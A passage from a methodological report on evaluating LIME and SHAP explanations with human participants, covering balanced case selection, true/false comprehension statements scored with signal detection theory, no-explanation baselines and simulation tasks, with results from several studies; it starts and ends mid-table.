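| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 82% |

In the first study, the model's score made analysts less accurate, and explanations appeared to recover much of the loss, though not by a statistically significant amount. In the second, the score made analysts more accurate, and explanations made no detectable difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected little fraud may have done badly when half the transactions were fraudulent. They also changed other things between the studies, such as letting analysts pass suspicious transactions to a senior colleague, so the fraud rate may not fully explain the difference in results.

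At the realistic rate of 15% fraud, somebody who approved every transaction would be 85% accurate, which is higher than every result in the right-hand column. LIME had the highest accuracy in that column, but analysts using it caught only 39% of the frauds, compared with 49% when they saw the score alone. That difference could be chance, but overall accuracy would hide even a real one. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each kind of case, whichever mix they choose.

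Balanced cases are easier to justify with lay participants, who lack the experience to know how often to expect fraud. They may still assume that a model in a study is usually right, so the instructions should state roughly how many of its predictions are wrong. Balance also helps in a yes/no survey, because researchers can compare the answers for right and wrong predictions. If people say "yes, I understood" equally often for both, the explanations may be making mistakes look reasonable.

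### How many features to show

The simplest way to keep a chart readable is to build a model with few features. Jalali et al. and Kaufman et al. both used five, so a chart could show every feature in the model. But people who can read a chart of five features may struggle with a model that uses a hundred.

The fraud model used 111 features, and Jesus and colleagues showed the analysts the top six for each transaction. Across the experiment, SHAP's charts included 89 of the features and LIME's only 34, and one feature appeared in about 90% of the LIME charts. This repetition could help people learn what the model usually relies on, or it could make them stop reading. A researcher who picks a few cases by hand could easily miss it, so it helps to count how often each feature appears before choosing the set.

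Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP charts to save effort mainly when there are too many features to keep in mind. They used five features in their first experiment and thirteen in their second, and the charts had no significant effect on accuracy or mental effort in either. In the first, students were right 61% of the time with SHAP charts and 59% without. The two experiments also used different data, participants and designs, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of features.

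### Real, hidden and rescaled features

Jalali and colleagues called their features F1 to F5 because, in a trial run with the real names, people tended to answer from their own beliefs about things like crime rates instead of from the charts. *RankSHAP* (2024) reports a similar problem in a study where 30 participants used highlighted words to work out how a search model had ordered a set of passages. Even people who saw randomly chosen highlights did better than expected from an automatic test of the same highlights, probably because they already had ideas about the topics.

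Hiding the feature names makes it harder to answer without reading the chart, but it also removes much of what people use explanations for. Participants who see only "F4" can't judge whether it is a strange reason to refuse a loan. If Malhi and colleagues had renamed gender F4, participants could not have recognised the bias. Participants also have to memorise anonymous features, so a low score may partly reflect poor memory. A study with hidden names therefore tests whether people can read the charts, but provides little evidence about whether the charts would help them judge a real model.

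Rescaling usually goes with hidden feature names, because a value such as "6 rooms" would reveal the feature. Researchers have much less reason to rescale when the names are visible. The 2021 survey rescaled its values but kept the names, and participants complained about the decimals. A researcher can train the model on rescaled values and convert them back for display. Jesus and colleagues went further, replacing technical feature names with plain descriptions and converting seconds into days.

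The scale of the chart matters too. Jalali and colleagues' SHAP charts stretched to fill the space, so features with tiny effects could have long bars, and some participants mistook those features for strong influences. The researchers recommend using the same scale for every case. Ranges that changed from one home to the next confused LIME users. For example, F1 might be "between 0.26 and 0.36" for one low-price home and "below 0.26" for another.

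Researchers can keep real feature names and still find out whether people are relying on what they already believe. Before their second experiment, Weerts and colleagues showed 20 students cases from a model that predicted school grades and asked whether each feature value made a pass more likely, less likely or neither. The answers agreed strongly with the SHAP values for most cases, so participants could often have described the model's reasons without looking at a chart. Researchers could use the same kind of pretest to find cases where the model contradicts common beliefs, for example where a high income raises the estimated risk of default, because participants who get those cases right have probably read the chart.

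Real names with a pretest are better for most surveys. Hidden names suit a narrower comparison of two chart designs, where participants' prior beliefs would only add noise.

### A balanced set of cases

Suppose a researcher wants 16 cases from a model that refuses a loan when the estimated risk of default is above 50%. To know which predictions were right, the researcher needs past loans that a lender granted, including some that this model would have refused.

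| Estimated risk | Model's decision | Applicant repaid | Applicant defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | Approve | 2 cases (model right) | 2 cases (model wrong) |
| 40–48% | Approve | 2 cases (model right) | 2 cases (model wrong) |
| 52–60% | Refuse | 2 cases (model wrong) | 2 cases (model right) |
| 80–90% | Refuse | 2 cases (model wrong) | 2 cases (model right) |

Half of the predictions are right, half are near the model's decision boundary and half are approvals. None of these properties predicts another, so a participant can't do well by assuming, for example, that every refusal is a mistake. One case from each pair can go into set A and the other into set B of a counterbalanced design. Cases where the model is confident and wrong will be the hardest to find, and the researcher may have to search thousands of past loans to find four.

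The overall percentage of yes answers from such a set doesn't apply directly to everyday use. Suppose people say yes to 60% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones. The survey average is 50%, but if the model is right 90% of the time in practice, the expected percentage of yes answers is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. This calculation corrects for the mix of cases, but not for any suspicion people develop after seeing the model fail so often.

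## Which comprehension questions have a right answer?

Asking participants only "Did you understand?" reveals little about comprehension, even with well-chosen cases, because nobody can mark the answer right or wrong. To measure tested comprehension, a researcher can instead give participants short statements about each explanation and ask whether each statement is true.

### Writing the statements

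Suppose a SHAP chart explains why a model gave a loan applicant an 80% risk of default. The chart starts at 20%, the risk for a reference applicant with low debts and no missed payments. It then adds 40 percentage points for this applicant's high debts and 20 for a missed payment. Participants could judge these statements:

| Statement | Answer |
|---|---|
| The high debts raised this estimate more than the missed payment did. | True |
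| The missed payment lowered this estimate. | False |
| Without the missed payment, the estimate would have been 60%. | The chart doesn't settle this |

Nobody can judge the statement about 60% from the chart alone, even though it looks like simple subtraction. Two different models can produce this exact chart, and the statement is true of one and false of the other. The first model, from the worked example of Shapley values at the start of this report, gives 50% for someone with high debts and no missed payment, and 30% for someone with a missed payment and low debts. The second gives 60% and 40% for the same two people. Researchers can check any statement they are unsure about by looking for two models that produce the same chart, where the statement is true of only one.

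The check also catches "High debts are the most important factor for all applicants", since the chart covers only one applicant.

False statements are easy to write by reversing the direction of an effect or swapping two features. About half of the statements that can be checked against the chart should be false, and each should make only one claim. If a participant rejects "The model uses all seven features, and glucose is the most important", the researcher can't tell which claim they doubted. It also helps to avoid statements that people could judge from common sense. Almost anyone would guess that high debts raise the risk of default, but comparing the sizes of two effects usually requires the chart.

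A right answer may show very little about whether a participant understands the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding the model behind it. Someone who can find the longest bar in a chart may not know what the bar's length means or how the model would treat another applicant. A survey should therefore include several kinds of statement and report the results for each kind separately.

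### Allowing for people who say yes to everything

Response bias affects true/false answers too. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge ten true statements and ten false ones:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Called a true statement true | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Called a false statement true | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct answers | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.44 | 1.37 |

If the researcher had used only true statements, Ana would have seemed to understand more than Ben. Her answers to the false statements show that she says "true" to nearly everything.

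Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates people's ability to tell true from false from their readiness to say "true". The hit rate *H* is the proportion of true statements that a person calls true, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the proportion of false statements that they call true. Sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.282 standard deviations above the mean, so *z*(0.9) = 1.282. Ana's sensitivity is 1.282 − 0.842 = 0.44, and Ben's is 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37. Someone who can't tell true statements from false ones scores about zero, however often they say "true".

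The theory assumes that each statement seems more or less true to the participant, who says "true" when this impression is strong enough. *d′* measures how far apart the impressions from true and false statements are on average. A second number measures how strong an impression the person requires:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Ana's value is −1.06, a strong leaning towards "true", and Ben's is 0.16, a slight leaning towards "false".

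If a participant gets every true statement right, *z*(1) is infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number of "true" answers and 1 to the number of statements, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11. Twenty statements are also too few to rank individuals reliably. Ana and Ben differ by 0.93, but the standard error of that difference is also about 0.9, so Ben may just have been lucky. Group averages are much more reliable.

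The 2021 sales survey had no equivalent of false statements, so nobody can calculate *d′* for its participants or tell how many of the 86 yes answers in the LIME group came from people like Ana.

### Statements that an explanation cannot settle

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, an online research platform. Of these, 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw models that used measurements such as glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone had a high risk of a disease.

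Each participant saw four types of explanation in random order:

- The *model architecture* was the model itself, printed as an equation or a decision tree.
- The *decision surface* was a map of how the prediction would change if two measurements changed and the rest stayed the same.
- The *counterfactual* was a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.
- *Feature importance* was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall.

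For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it left unspecified. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation", and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For example, one statement about a feature importance explanation was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the bars showed how much each measurement mattered but not in which direction.

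| Explanation | Right about conveyed information | Right about unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures follow from the published regression coefficients.)

Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so with three of the four explanations people did worse than guessing on unspecified information. Participants rated the decision surface the easiest to understand, followed by feature importance, the counterfactual and the model architecture, which matches the order of their scores on conveyed information. But they scored lowest on unspecified information with the two explanations they found easiest. Xuan and colleagues concluded that easily understood explanations are more likely to mislead.

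People who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered incorrectly on questions about conveyed information, but less confident on questions about unspecified information. The second difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture. A survey that asked only whether people understood would probably have recorded many of these confident mistakes as successes.

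The evidence that easy explanations mislead more is weaker than the evidence that people over-interpret explanations in general. On statements about unspecified information, the counterfactual scored significantly higher than each of the other three explanations, but the regression showed no significant difference between feature importance and model architecture. People over-interpreted model architecture about as often as the easy explanations, even though it was the hardest to understand. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder than others.

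People may also have answered from what they already knew. Most people have heard that a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes, so they could call the statement about BMI true without misreading the chart. A no-explanation group would have shown how many people believed the statement anyway, but the study didn't have one.

Another possible reason is that participants were reluctant to choose "cannot infer". On average, they chose it 1.875 times in eight answers. The percentages in the table imply that about 1.1 of those choices were right and about 0.8 were for statements that the explanation did settle. People therefore chose "cannot infer" for roughly 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong. Treating these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a *d′* of only about 0.3.

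If an explanation that looks clear makes people less willing to choose "cannot infer", their scores on conveyed information will rise and their scores on unspecified information will fall. This could happen even if they are no better or worse at telling the two apart. To check for this, researchers would need to report how often people chose "cannot infer" for each type of explanation and statement.

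### Do people over-interpret SHAP charts too?

Xuan and colleagues used logistic regression and decision trees, which people can inspect directly, so that they could be sure every explanation was accurate. They didn't test LIME or SHAP, and their feature importance chart described the whole model, unlike a feature attribution for a single prediction.

The follow-up study, *Explanation Navigator*, used SHAP charts of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One group of 54 people saw only the charts and a short note about what they conveyed. They correctly answered 67.6% of the questions whose answer was in the chart, but only 28.7% of those where the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". According to their instructions, the quiz was about whether the chart gave them enough information.

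Some questions could be answered from the SHAP chart, such as which two factors had the biggest impact on an applicant's score and whether a factor's current value had contributed positively or negatively. The chart doesn't show the answers to other questions, including whether the score would rise if that factor increased, what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50, and whether the factor was the most important for everyone.

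Interviews with nine other people suggest how the mistakes happen. Four assumed they could tell from the direction of a feature's current effect what would happen if its value increased. One reasoned that "those three features contributed negatively, so their values were low" and needed to go up. But a feature can have a negative effect because its value is too high, or because of how it combines with other features.

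"Cannot tell" was the right answer to six of the ten questions in the main study. Someone who always chose it would have scored 60%, more than the average for people who saw only the chart. Reporting separate scores for the "cannot tell" questions and the others, as *Explanation Navigator* does, is therefore better than relying on the total. Making "cannot tell" right for only about a third of the questions would also lower the score someone could get by always choosing it.

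### "Cannot tell" and "I don't know"

Participants who answer "cannot tell from this explanation" are making a claim about the chart, not just saying that they don't know. If a survey offers only "cannot tell", unsure participants may choose it to mean "I don't know" and get credit for noticing a limitation they never considered. This might partly explain why people who correctly chose "cannot infer" in Xuan and colleagues' study were less confident than people who got it wrong. But the least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than the average participant (1.95 times, compared with 1.875), which suggests that most people weren't using it to mean "I don't know".

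Adding an "I don't know" option creates a different problem, because some people guess when they are unsure and others don't. Suppose two people each know the answers to six of ten true/false statements. One guesses the rest and scores 8 on average, while the other answers "I don't know" and scores 6. If charts make people more willing to guess, the group with charts will score higher even if it has learned nothing.

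Penalties for wrong answers reduce this difference only if guessing doesn't raise the score on average. If a right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing raises the average score whenever the chance of being right is above one third. A pure guess on a true/false statement would gain half a point on average.

For comparing groups, it is usually better to leave out "I don't know" and ask for a confidence rating after each answer. Unsure participants can then give a low rating, so the researcher can distinguish a lucky guess from a confident answer. If the chart doesn't show whether some statements are true, the options should be "true", "false" and "the chart doesn't settle this", with an example of each in the instructions.

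Offering "I don't know" as an answer does less harm in an opinion question, because there is no right answer to guess. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* offered it separately from a four-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", so participants with no opinion didn't have to choose a side.

### Asking what a number means

Rago and colleagues compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which sets one feature to a baseline value, leaves the others alone and records how much the prediction falls or rises. For the loan applicant, removing the missed payment lowers the risk from 80% to 50%, so Occlusion-1 gives it 30 points. Removing the high debts instead lowers the risk to 30%, so they get 50 points. SHAP gives the same features 20 and 40 points, as in the chart above.

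Occlusion-1 values are easier to describe but don't have to add up to any particular total. In one of the fictitious patient files that Rago and colleagues used, a 65-year-old female smoker with difficulty swallowing had an estimated 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. Occlusion-1 assigned 30.8 points to her difficulty swallowing and 28.7 to her age. These two values alone add up to almost twice her estimated risk.

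Rago and colleagues analysed answers from 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant saw four patients, one at high risk and one at low risk with each method. For each patient, they named the most important feature in the explanation and rated how well they thought they had understood it. On the next page, they chose what a feature's percentage meant from four descriptions:

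- the change in predicted risk if the feature went back to its baseline value (right for Occlusion-1);
- a representative importance of the feature's value relative to the baseline, based on different combinations of the other features' values (right for SHAP);
- the part of the predicted risk that comes from the feature;
- the risk that the algorithm predicts, on average, for patients with that value.

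The paper gives its results as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Odds of *o* correspond to a proportion of *o*/(1 + *o*), so the public's odds of 0.46 for SHAP mean that about 32% of their answers were right.

| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Right description, SHAP | 32% (19–43%) | 24% (11–47%) |
| Right description, Occlusion-1 | 24% (9–38%) | 39% (28–52%) |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 25% |
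| Mean self-rating, SHAP chart (0–10) | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Mean self-rating, Occlusion-1 chart (0–10) | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Mean self-rating, Occlusion-1 text (0–10) | 6.55 | 6.73 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Only the medical students' result for Occlusion-1 was clearly better than guessing, and the scores for the two methods did not differ significantly in either sample. Yet average self-ratings were above the middle of the scale for every explanation. The public gave Occlusion-1 text the highest rating, although they did no better than chance at saying what Occlusion-1 percentages meant.

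People did much better at naming the most important feature. Seventy-two percent of the public and 86% of the students got it right at least three times out of four. Rago and colleagues used this question as an attention check and excluded five members of the public who got all four wrong, but it is also an easy comprehension question. Most people could find the largest effect, though few could say what its size meant. People who rated their understanding at 6 may have been thinking mainly of what they could do easily.

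The question about percentages was probably too strict for SHAP. The healthy baseline patient's risk was presumably close to zero, so the SHAP values for another patient add up to nearly all of that patient's predicted risk. This makes it reasonable to describe a SHAP value as the part of the predicted risk that comes from the feature. A participant who understood SHAP fairly well could have chosen that description and been marked wrong.

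Others could have answered correctly without understanding. A note above each SHAP chart described the percentages as an indicative importance "aggregated over various combinations of values for other features". This wording is very close to the right answer, so people who remembered it could have matched the phrases.

Concrete statements would avoid both problems. For example, participants could judge whether the percentages for all the features add up to the difference between this patient's risk and the baseline patient's. This is true of SHAP and generally false of Occlusion-1. They could also judge whether the patient's risk would fall by the percentage shown if her difficulty swallowing went away and nothing else changed. This is true of Occlusion-1, but participants can't tell from a SHAP chart whether it is true.

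### Separating format from content

Everyone in Rago and colleagues' study saw SHAP as charts, but only half saw Occlusion-1 that way. The other half saw it as text, with lines such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111% (relative to no indigestion)". When the researchers combined the chart and text ratings, the public rated Occlusion-1 0.45 points easier to understand than SHAP, and the students rated it 0.58 points easier. These ratings don't show that people prefer simpler calculations, because the two methods were also presented in different formats.

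Comparing the formats separately gives a less simple result:

| Difference in self-rated understanding | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 chart minus SHAP chart | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Occlusion-1 text minus SHAP chart | 0.80* | 0.67* |
| Occlusion-1 text minus Occlusion-1 chart | 1.06* | −0.09 |

(\* statistically significant. The figures are regression estimates, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the averages above.)

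Both charts use bars, so comparing them isolates the effect of content, which made almost no difference to the public. The effect of format shows up in the comparison between Occlusion-1 text and Occlusion-1 charts, because their numbers come from the same method. The public clearly preferred the text, so their preference for Occlusion-1 seems to have come from preferring to read sentences.

The students' results don't fit this explanation as well. They gave Occlusion-1 similarly high ratings in both formats, which suggests that content mattered more to them. But the difference between the two charts could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The comparison between text and charts is also imprecise, because different people saw the two formats. For the students, its confidence interval runs from −0.97 to 0.79.

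Even the charts differed in more than content. Each method had its own note explaining the percentages, and the Occlusion-1 note was more straightforward. Features that lowered the risk were blue in the SHAP charts and green in the Occlusion-1 charts. The researchers also didn't make a text version of SHAP, because they couldn't see how to put its values into sentences that were both accurate and manageable, so the experiment can't show whether text would have helped SHAP as much as it helped Occlusion-1.

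Trust followed a similar but less consistent pattern. Both samples trusted Occlusion-1 slightly more than SHAP overall. In the separate comparisons with the SHAP charts, the public trusted only the text version of Occlusion-1 significantly more, while the students trusted only the chart version significantly more.

In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay participants rated SHAP charts as easier to understand when written explanations accompanied them. The text gave them new information as well as a new format, so either could have raised the ratings. To isolate the effect of format, a study must compare the chart with text that replaces it and contains the same features, numbers and definitions. To compare LIME with SHAP as well, the study needs all four combinations of method and format, with the same statements for everyone who sees a given method.

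### What to ask a no-explanation group

Someone who hasn't seen a chart can't know which bar was longest. If a researcher asks anyway, the group that saw the chart will score much higher, but the result will show only that people can find information in front of them. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) points out the opposite problem in an earlier study of explanations, which reported an average accuracy of about 81% but had no control group, so nobody can tell whether the explanations improved anything.

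The solution is to ask both groups questions about the model that they could answer from the cases they have seen. *Why not both?* (2023) used a model that predicted whether people earned more than $100,000 a year. One group saw only the model's predictions, while another also saw SHAP explanations and measures of the model's confidence and accuracy. Two more groups saw confidence information but no explanations. After 12 practice cases and 16 main ones, everyone answered the same nine questions. Three were about which features mattered most or least, and the rest were about what would change a prediction, what the model would predict and whether a prediction was right.

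People without explanations had a reasonable chance of answering these questions correctly, because they could look for patterns across 28 cases. But the researchers excluded people in the explanation group who got fewer than two of three questions about reading the charts right, and they didn't use a similar test to exclude people from the other groups. The explanation group may therefore have contained more careful readers, which would raise its scores even if people learned nothing from the charts. A fairer method is to keep everyone who was assigned to a group, or to screen all participants with the same general test before assigning them.

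A task can also give people everything they need to answer without an explanation. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, showed 271 people how five friends had rated ten restaurants and which restaurant a system recommended. The system might choose the restaurant with the highest total rating, for example. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a sentence explaining the choice, and some saw the sentence with a chart. Since the ratings were always visible, people without explanations could work out the rule themselves. All three groups did the same six scored tasks, and the explanations raised neither tested nor self-rated understanding. These rules were much simpler than most models that people explain with LIME or SHAP, so participants may not have needed much help.

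For the loan model, a researcher could show every group the same 16 applicants, remove the charts, and then ask everyone to judge statements such as "For most of these applicants, the number of missed payments affected the estimate more than income did." The researcher can check the answers by calculating the SHAP values for all 16. But LIME may rank the features differently, so a survey comparing the two methods should use only statements on which they agree, or statements about the model's actual outputs.

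The no-explanation group's score shows how much people can work out from the cases and common sense. If that group gets 68% of the shared statements right and the SHAP group gets 75%, the charts added about 7 percentage points. Comparing 75% with the 50% expected from guessing would make the benefit look more than three times as large. The groups with charts can then answer extra statements with a chart on the screen, to show how well they read it. The no-explanation group should skip these extra statements, but the answers can help compare LIME with SHAP.

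## Do explanations help people predict the model?

A researcher can ask every group to predict the model's output, whether or not the group has seen explanations. The simplest version of this simulation task has two possible answers, such as "approve" or "refuse". The researcher runs the model and scores each prediction against its output, so a prediction that matches counts as correct even if the model made a mistake.

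### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a new input. Suppose the loan model refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 50%. Participants first study several applicants and the model's decisions, with or without SHAP charts. They then see a new applicant with low debts and a missed payment, and predict whether the model will approve or refuse the loan. The model estimates this applicant's risk at 30%, so the right answer is "approve".

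In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and its output, then predict what the model will do after a change. For example, suppose the model puts the risk of an applicant with high debts and a missed payment at 80% and refuses the application. Participants predict whether it would still refuse if the debts were low. One group also sees the SHAP chart for the original applicant, which starts at 20% and adds 40 points for the debts and 20 for the missed payment. Subtracting the 40 points for the debts suggests a risk of about 40%, so a participant would probably answer "approve", which is correct.

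Different models can produce the same chart, so even someone who reads every chart well will get some items wrong. Researchers should therefore compare groups instead of expecting perfect scores.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

In the forward test, a SHAP chart for the new applicant would give away the answer, because participants could add up the bars and see whether the total is above 50%. This is called answer leakage. The group with charts would score almost 100% by adding, without having learned how the model treats other applicants.

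Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that three earlier studies had people predict a model's outputs for the same items that the explanations described. One was Dong Nguyen's *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (2018). According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier study had compared explanations with a baseline in which people saw the same examples without explanations. People in a study like Nguyen's could therefore score well because an explanation made the output easy to guess for one text, even if it didn't help them predict the output for the next.

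The usual solution is to explain one set of cases and test people on another. In a counterfactual test, researchers can leave the chart on the screen, because it explains the original output, which participants already know.

An experiment with simpler explanations suggests how much it matters whether people can see the explanation while predicting. In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 online participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Some participants learned from a decision tree that approximated the whole model. On the mushroom data, they predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly with the tree in front of them and 63.9% without it. They could find a predicted class by following the tree's branches, so the 78.7% partly measures how well they read the tree. The 63.9% is closer to what they had learned, but it isn't a no-explanation baseline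 because the same people had seen the tree on other trials.

Other participants in that study saw a table of weights and had to multiply each weight by its feature value, then add the results. Rawshan and colleagues hid the total so that people would have to read the explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly with or without the weights in view. In an earlier interview study by the same team, some people had ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which features raised or lowered the prediction.

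### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed five features with their weights, along with the total and the predicted output.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model would very probably make the same prediction.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that led to a different prediction.
- Prototype showed the most similar example from a set that the model used for comparison. This required a specially built model, so people in this condition predicted a different model from everyone else.
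- Composite combined the other four.

The researchers used two datasets. One contained short excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The other contained census records, from which a network predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so they weren't laypeople. The researchers excluded three of them and invited ten to return for a second combination of dataset and method, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

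The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again.

Participants couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its true answer, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

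Both tests needed balanced cases. Suppose a model classifies 18 of 20 reviews correctly. A participant who ignores the model and judges each review correctly would match it on 18, so explanations could raise the score by at most two. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so this strategy would succeed only half the time. In the counterfactual test, the edit changed the model's prediction in half the cases. Hase and Bansal also required an answer to every item. If people could skip items, a method that explained only a few cases clearly would look better than it should.

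The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose after people saw explanations, with both tests combined and 95% confidence intervals after the ±. It also shows how participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7.

| Method | Reviews: gain | Reviews: rating | Census: gain | Census: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 4.78 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 3.86 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 4.99 |
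| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 3.85 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | 4.61 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 4.45 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.20 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 4.47 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 5.10 |

Before explanations, participants averaged 62.7% accuracy on the reviews and 70.7% on the census records. In the table, only LIME on the census records produced a significant gain, with an interval from about 2 to 20 points (p = 0.014). Prototype also produced a significant gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test when the researchers combined the two datasets.

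LIME may have worked better on the census records because the same features, such as education and working hours, appear in every record. Learning that "funny" counts in favour of one review doesn't help with a review that doesn't contain the word. One item shows how LIME can fail on text even when people can still see the explained review. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave five of the review's words weights below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91. When three of those words were changed, the prediction became negative, which nobody could have expected from the weights.

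The LIME result rests on very few people, though it is often quoted as evidence that the method helps people predict a model. With 39 tests across ten combinations of method and dataset, each combination had about four participants. The intervals were calculated by repeatedly resampling people and items, which tends to make them too narrow when there are so few people. A standard correction for the ten comparisons in the table would also raise the LIME result's p-value to 0.14. Oddly, Composite explanations produced almost no gain on the census records even though they included LIME. The extra material may have distracted people from the LIME weights, or the LIME group may have been lucky.

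Participants saw the explanations only in the second round, on items they had already tried. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but no group did both rounds without them. The other four methods had an average gain of 3 points on the census records, which is a rough estimate of how much a second attempt helps. Practice therefore probably doesn't account for all of LIME's 11-point gain.

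### Did ratings track usefulness?

The ratings in the table came from the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?", which is very close to asking people whether they understood a prediction. LIME received the highest average rating on both datasets, but it noticeably improved people's predictions of the model on only one. On the census records, composite explanations received the second-highest rating but helped people predict the model the least.

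In the counterfactual test, participants rated an explanation and predicted an output for the same item, so Hase and Bansal also checked whether people were right more often after explanations they rated highly, as they should have been if ratings reflected usefulness. The estimated effect of moving from a rating of 4 to a 5 was between a 2.9-point fall and a 5.2-point rise in accuracy on the reviews, and between a 2.6-point fall and a 5.3-point rise on the census records.

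This result is no evidence that ratings are informative, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show they are useless. The study was too small to rule out a rise of 5 points for each step, which would add up to about 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared both LIME and SHAP with no explanation in a larger experiment, *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*. They divided 280 online participants into seven groups of 40. The model classified the emotion in photographs of faces. During training, participants saw one correct and one incorrect prediction for each of seven emotions. They then looked at 28 new photographs and said what emotion each face showed and what emotion the model would predict. The model was wrong about half of the photographs.

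One group saw only the photographs. Three groups also saw the areas picked out by LIME, SHAP or saliency maps, and a fifth saw outlines around facial features that the researchers' own method had linked to the expression. The five groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted the model (p = 0.07). The study had an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small effect of LIME or SHAP.

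The last two groups read descriptions such as "Lips Parted" and "Nose Wrinkled", with or without the outlines. Both predicted the model significantly better than the no-explanation group. Nahulanthran and colleagues conclude that text is especially important for understanding, but the explanations could also have helped by leaking the model's answers. Participants saw them on the test photographs, and the network that wrote the descriptions took the emotion model's output as an input. Somebody who reads that a nose is wrinkled can guess "disgust" without learning anything about how the model works. LIME and SHAP explanations could also have leaked answers, which makes their lack of a clear benefit more striking.

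In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to show explanations on test items without giving away the answer. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Peaks and valleys of similar size appeared elsewhere at random, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured band, to show them where to look. The band didn't reveal the class, so they still had to work out the rule.

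The researchers invented the rule in place of a real AI, and drew the bands to look like feature attributions instead of generating them with LIME or SHAP. This let them control exactly how much of each band covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

| Share of the band in the right place | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
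| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

Even with perfect explanations, some people predicted nearly every case correctly, while others stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw perfect bands could describe the rule correctly afterwards. Some of the others predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so a good score on a simulation task doesn't always mean someone can say how the model works.

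Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the bands were fully correct. With LIME or SHAP on a real model, neither the participant nor the researcher usually knows how accurate an explanation is, so assuming that ratings are informative would be risky. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the study had no group without bands.

### Could people be using common sense?

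The main objection to simulation tasks is that people may predict the model's output without understanding the model. Most people expect those with more education to earn more, and a model trained on census records probably learns the same pattern. A participant could score well by relying on this belief and ignoring the explanation.

The no-explanation condition measures how accurately people predict the model using such beliefs. In Hase and Bansal's study, participants predicted the model correctly about 71% of the time on the census records before they saw an explanation, and LIME added 11 percentage points. Jalali and colleagues' study of house prices had no such baseline.

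Subtracting the baseline answers the objection only partly, because an explanation can change when people use common sense. Suppose that a model behaves as most people expect on ten items and surprises them on another ten:

| Mean correct answers | Expected behaviour | Surprising behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
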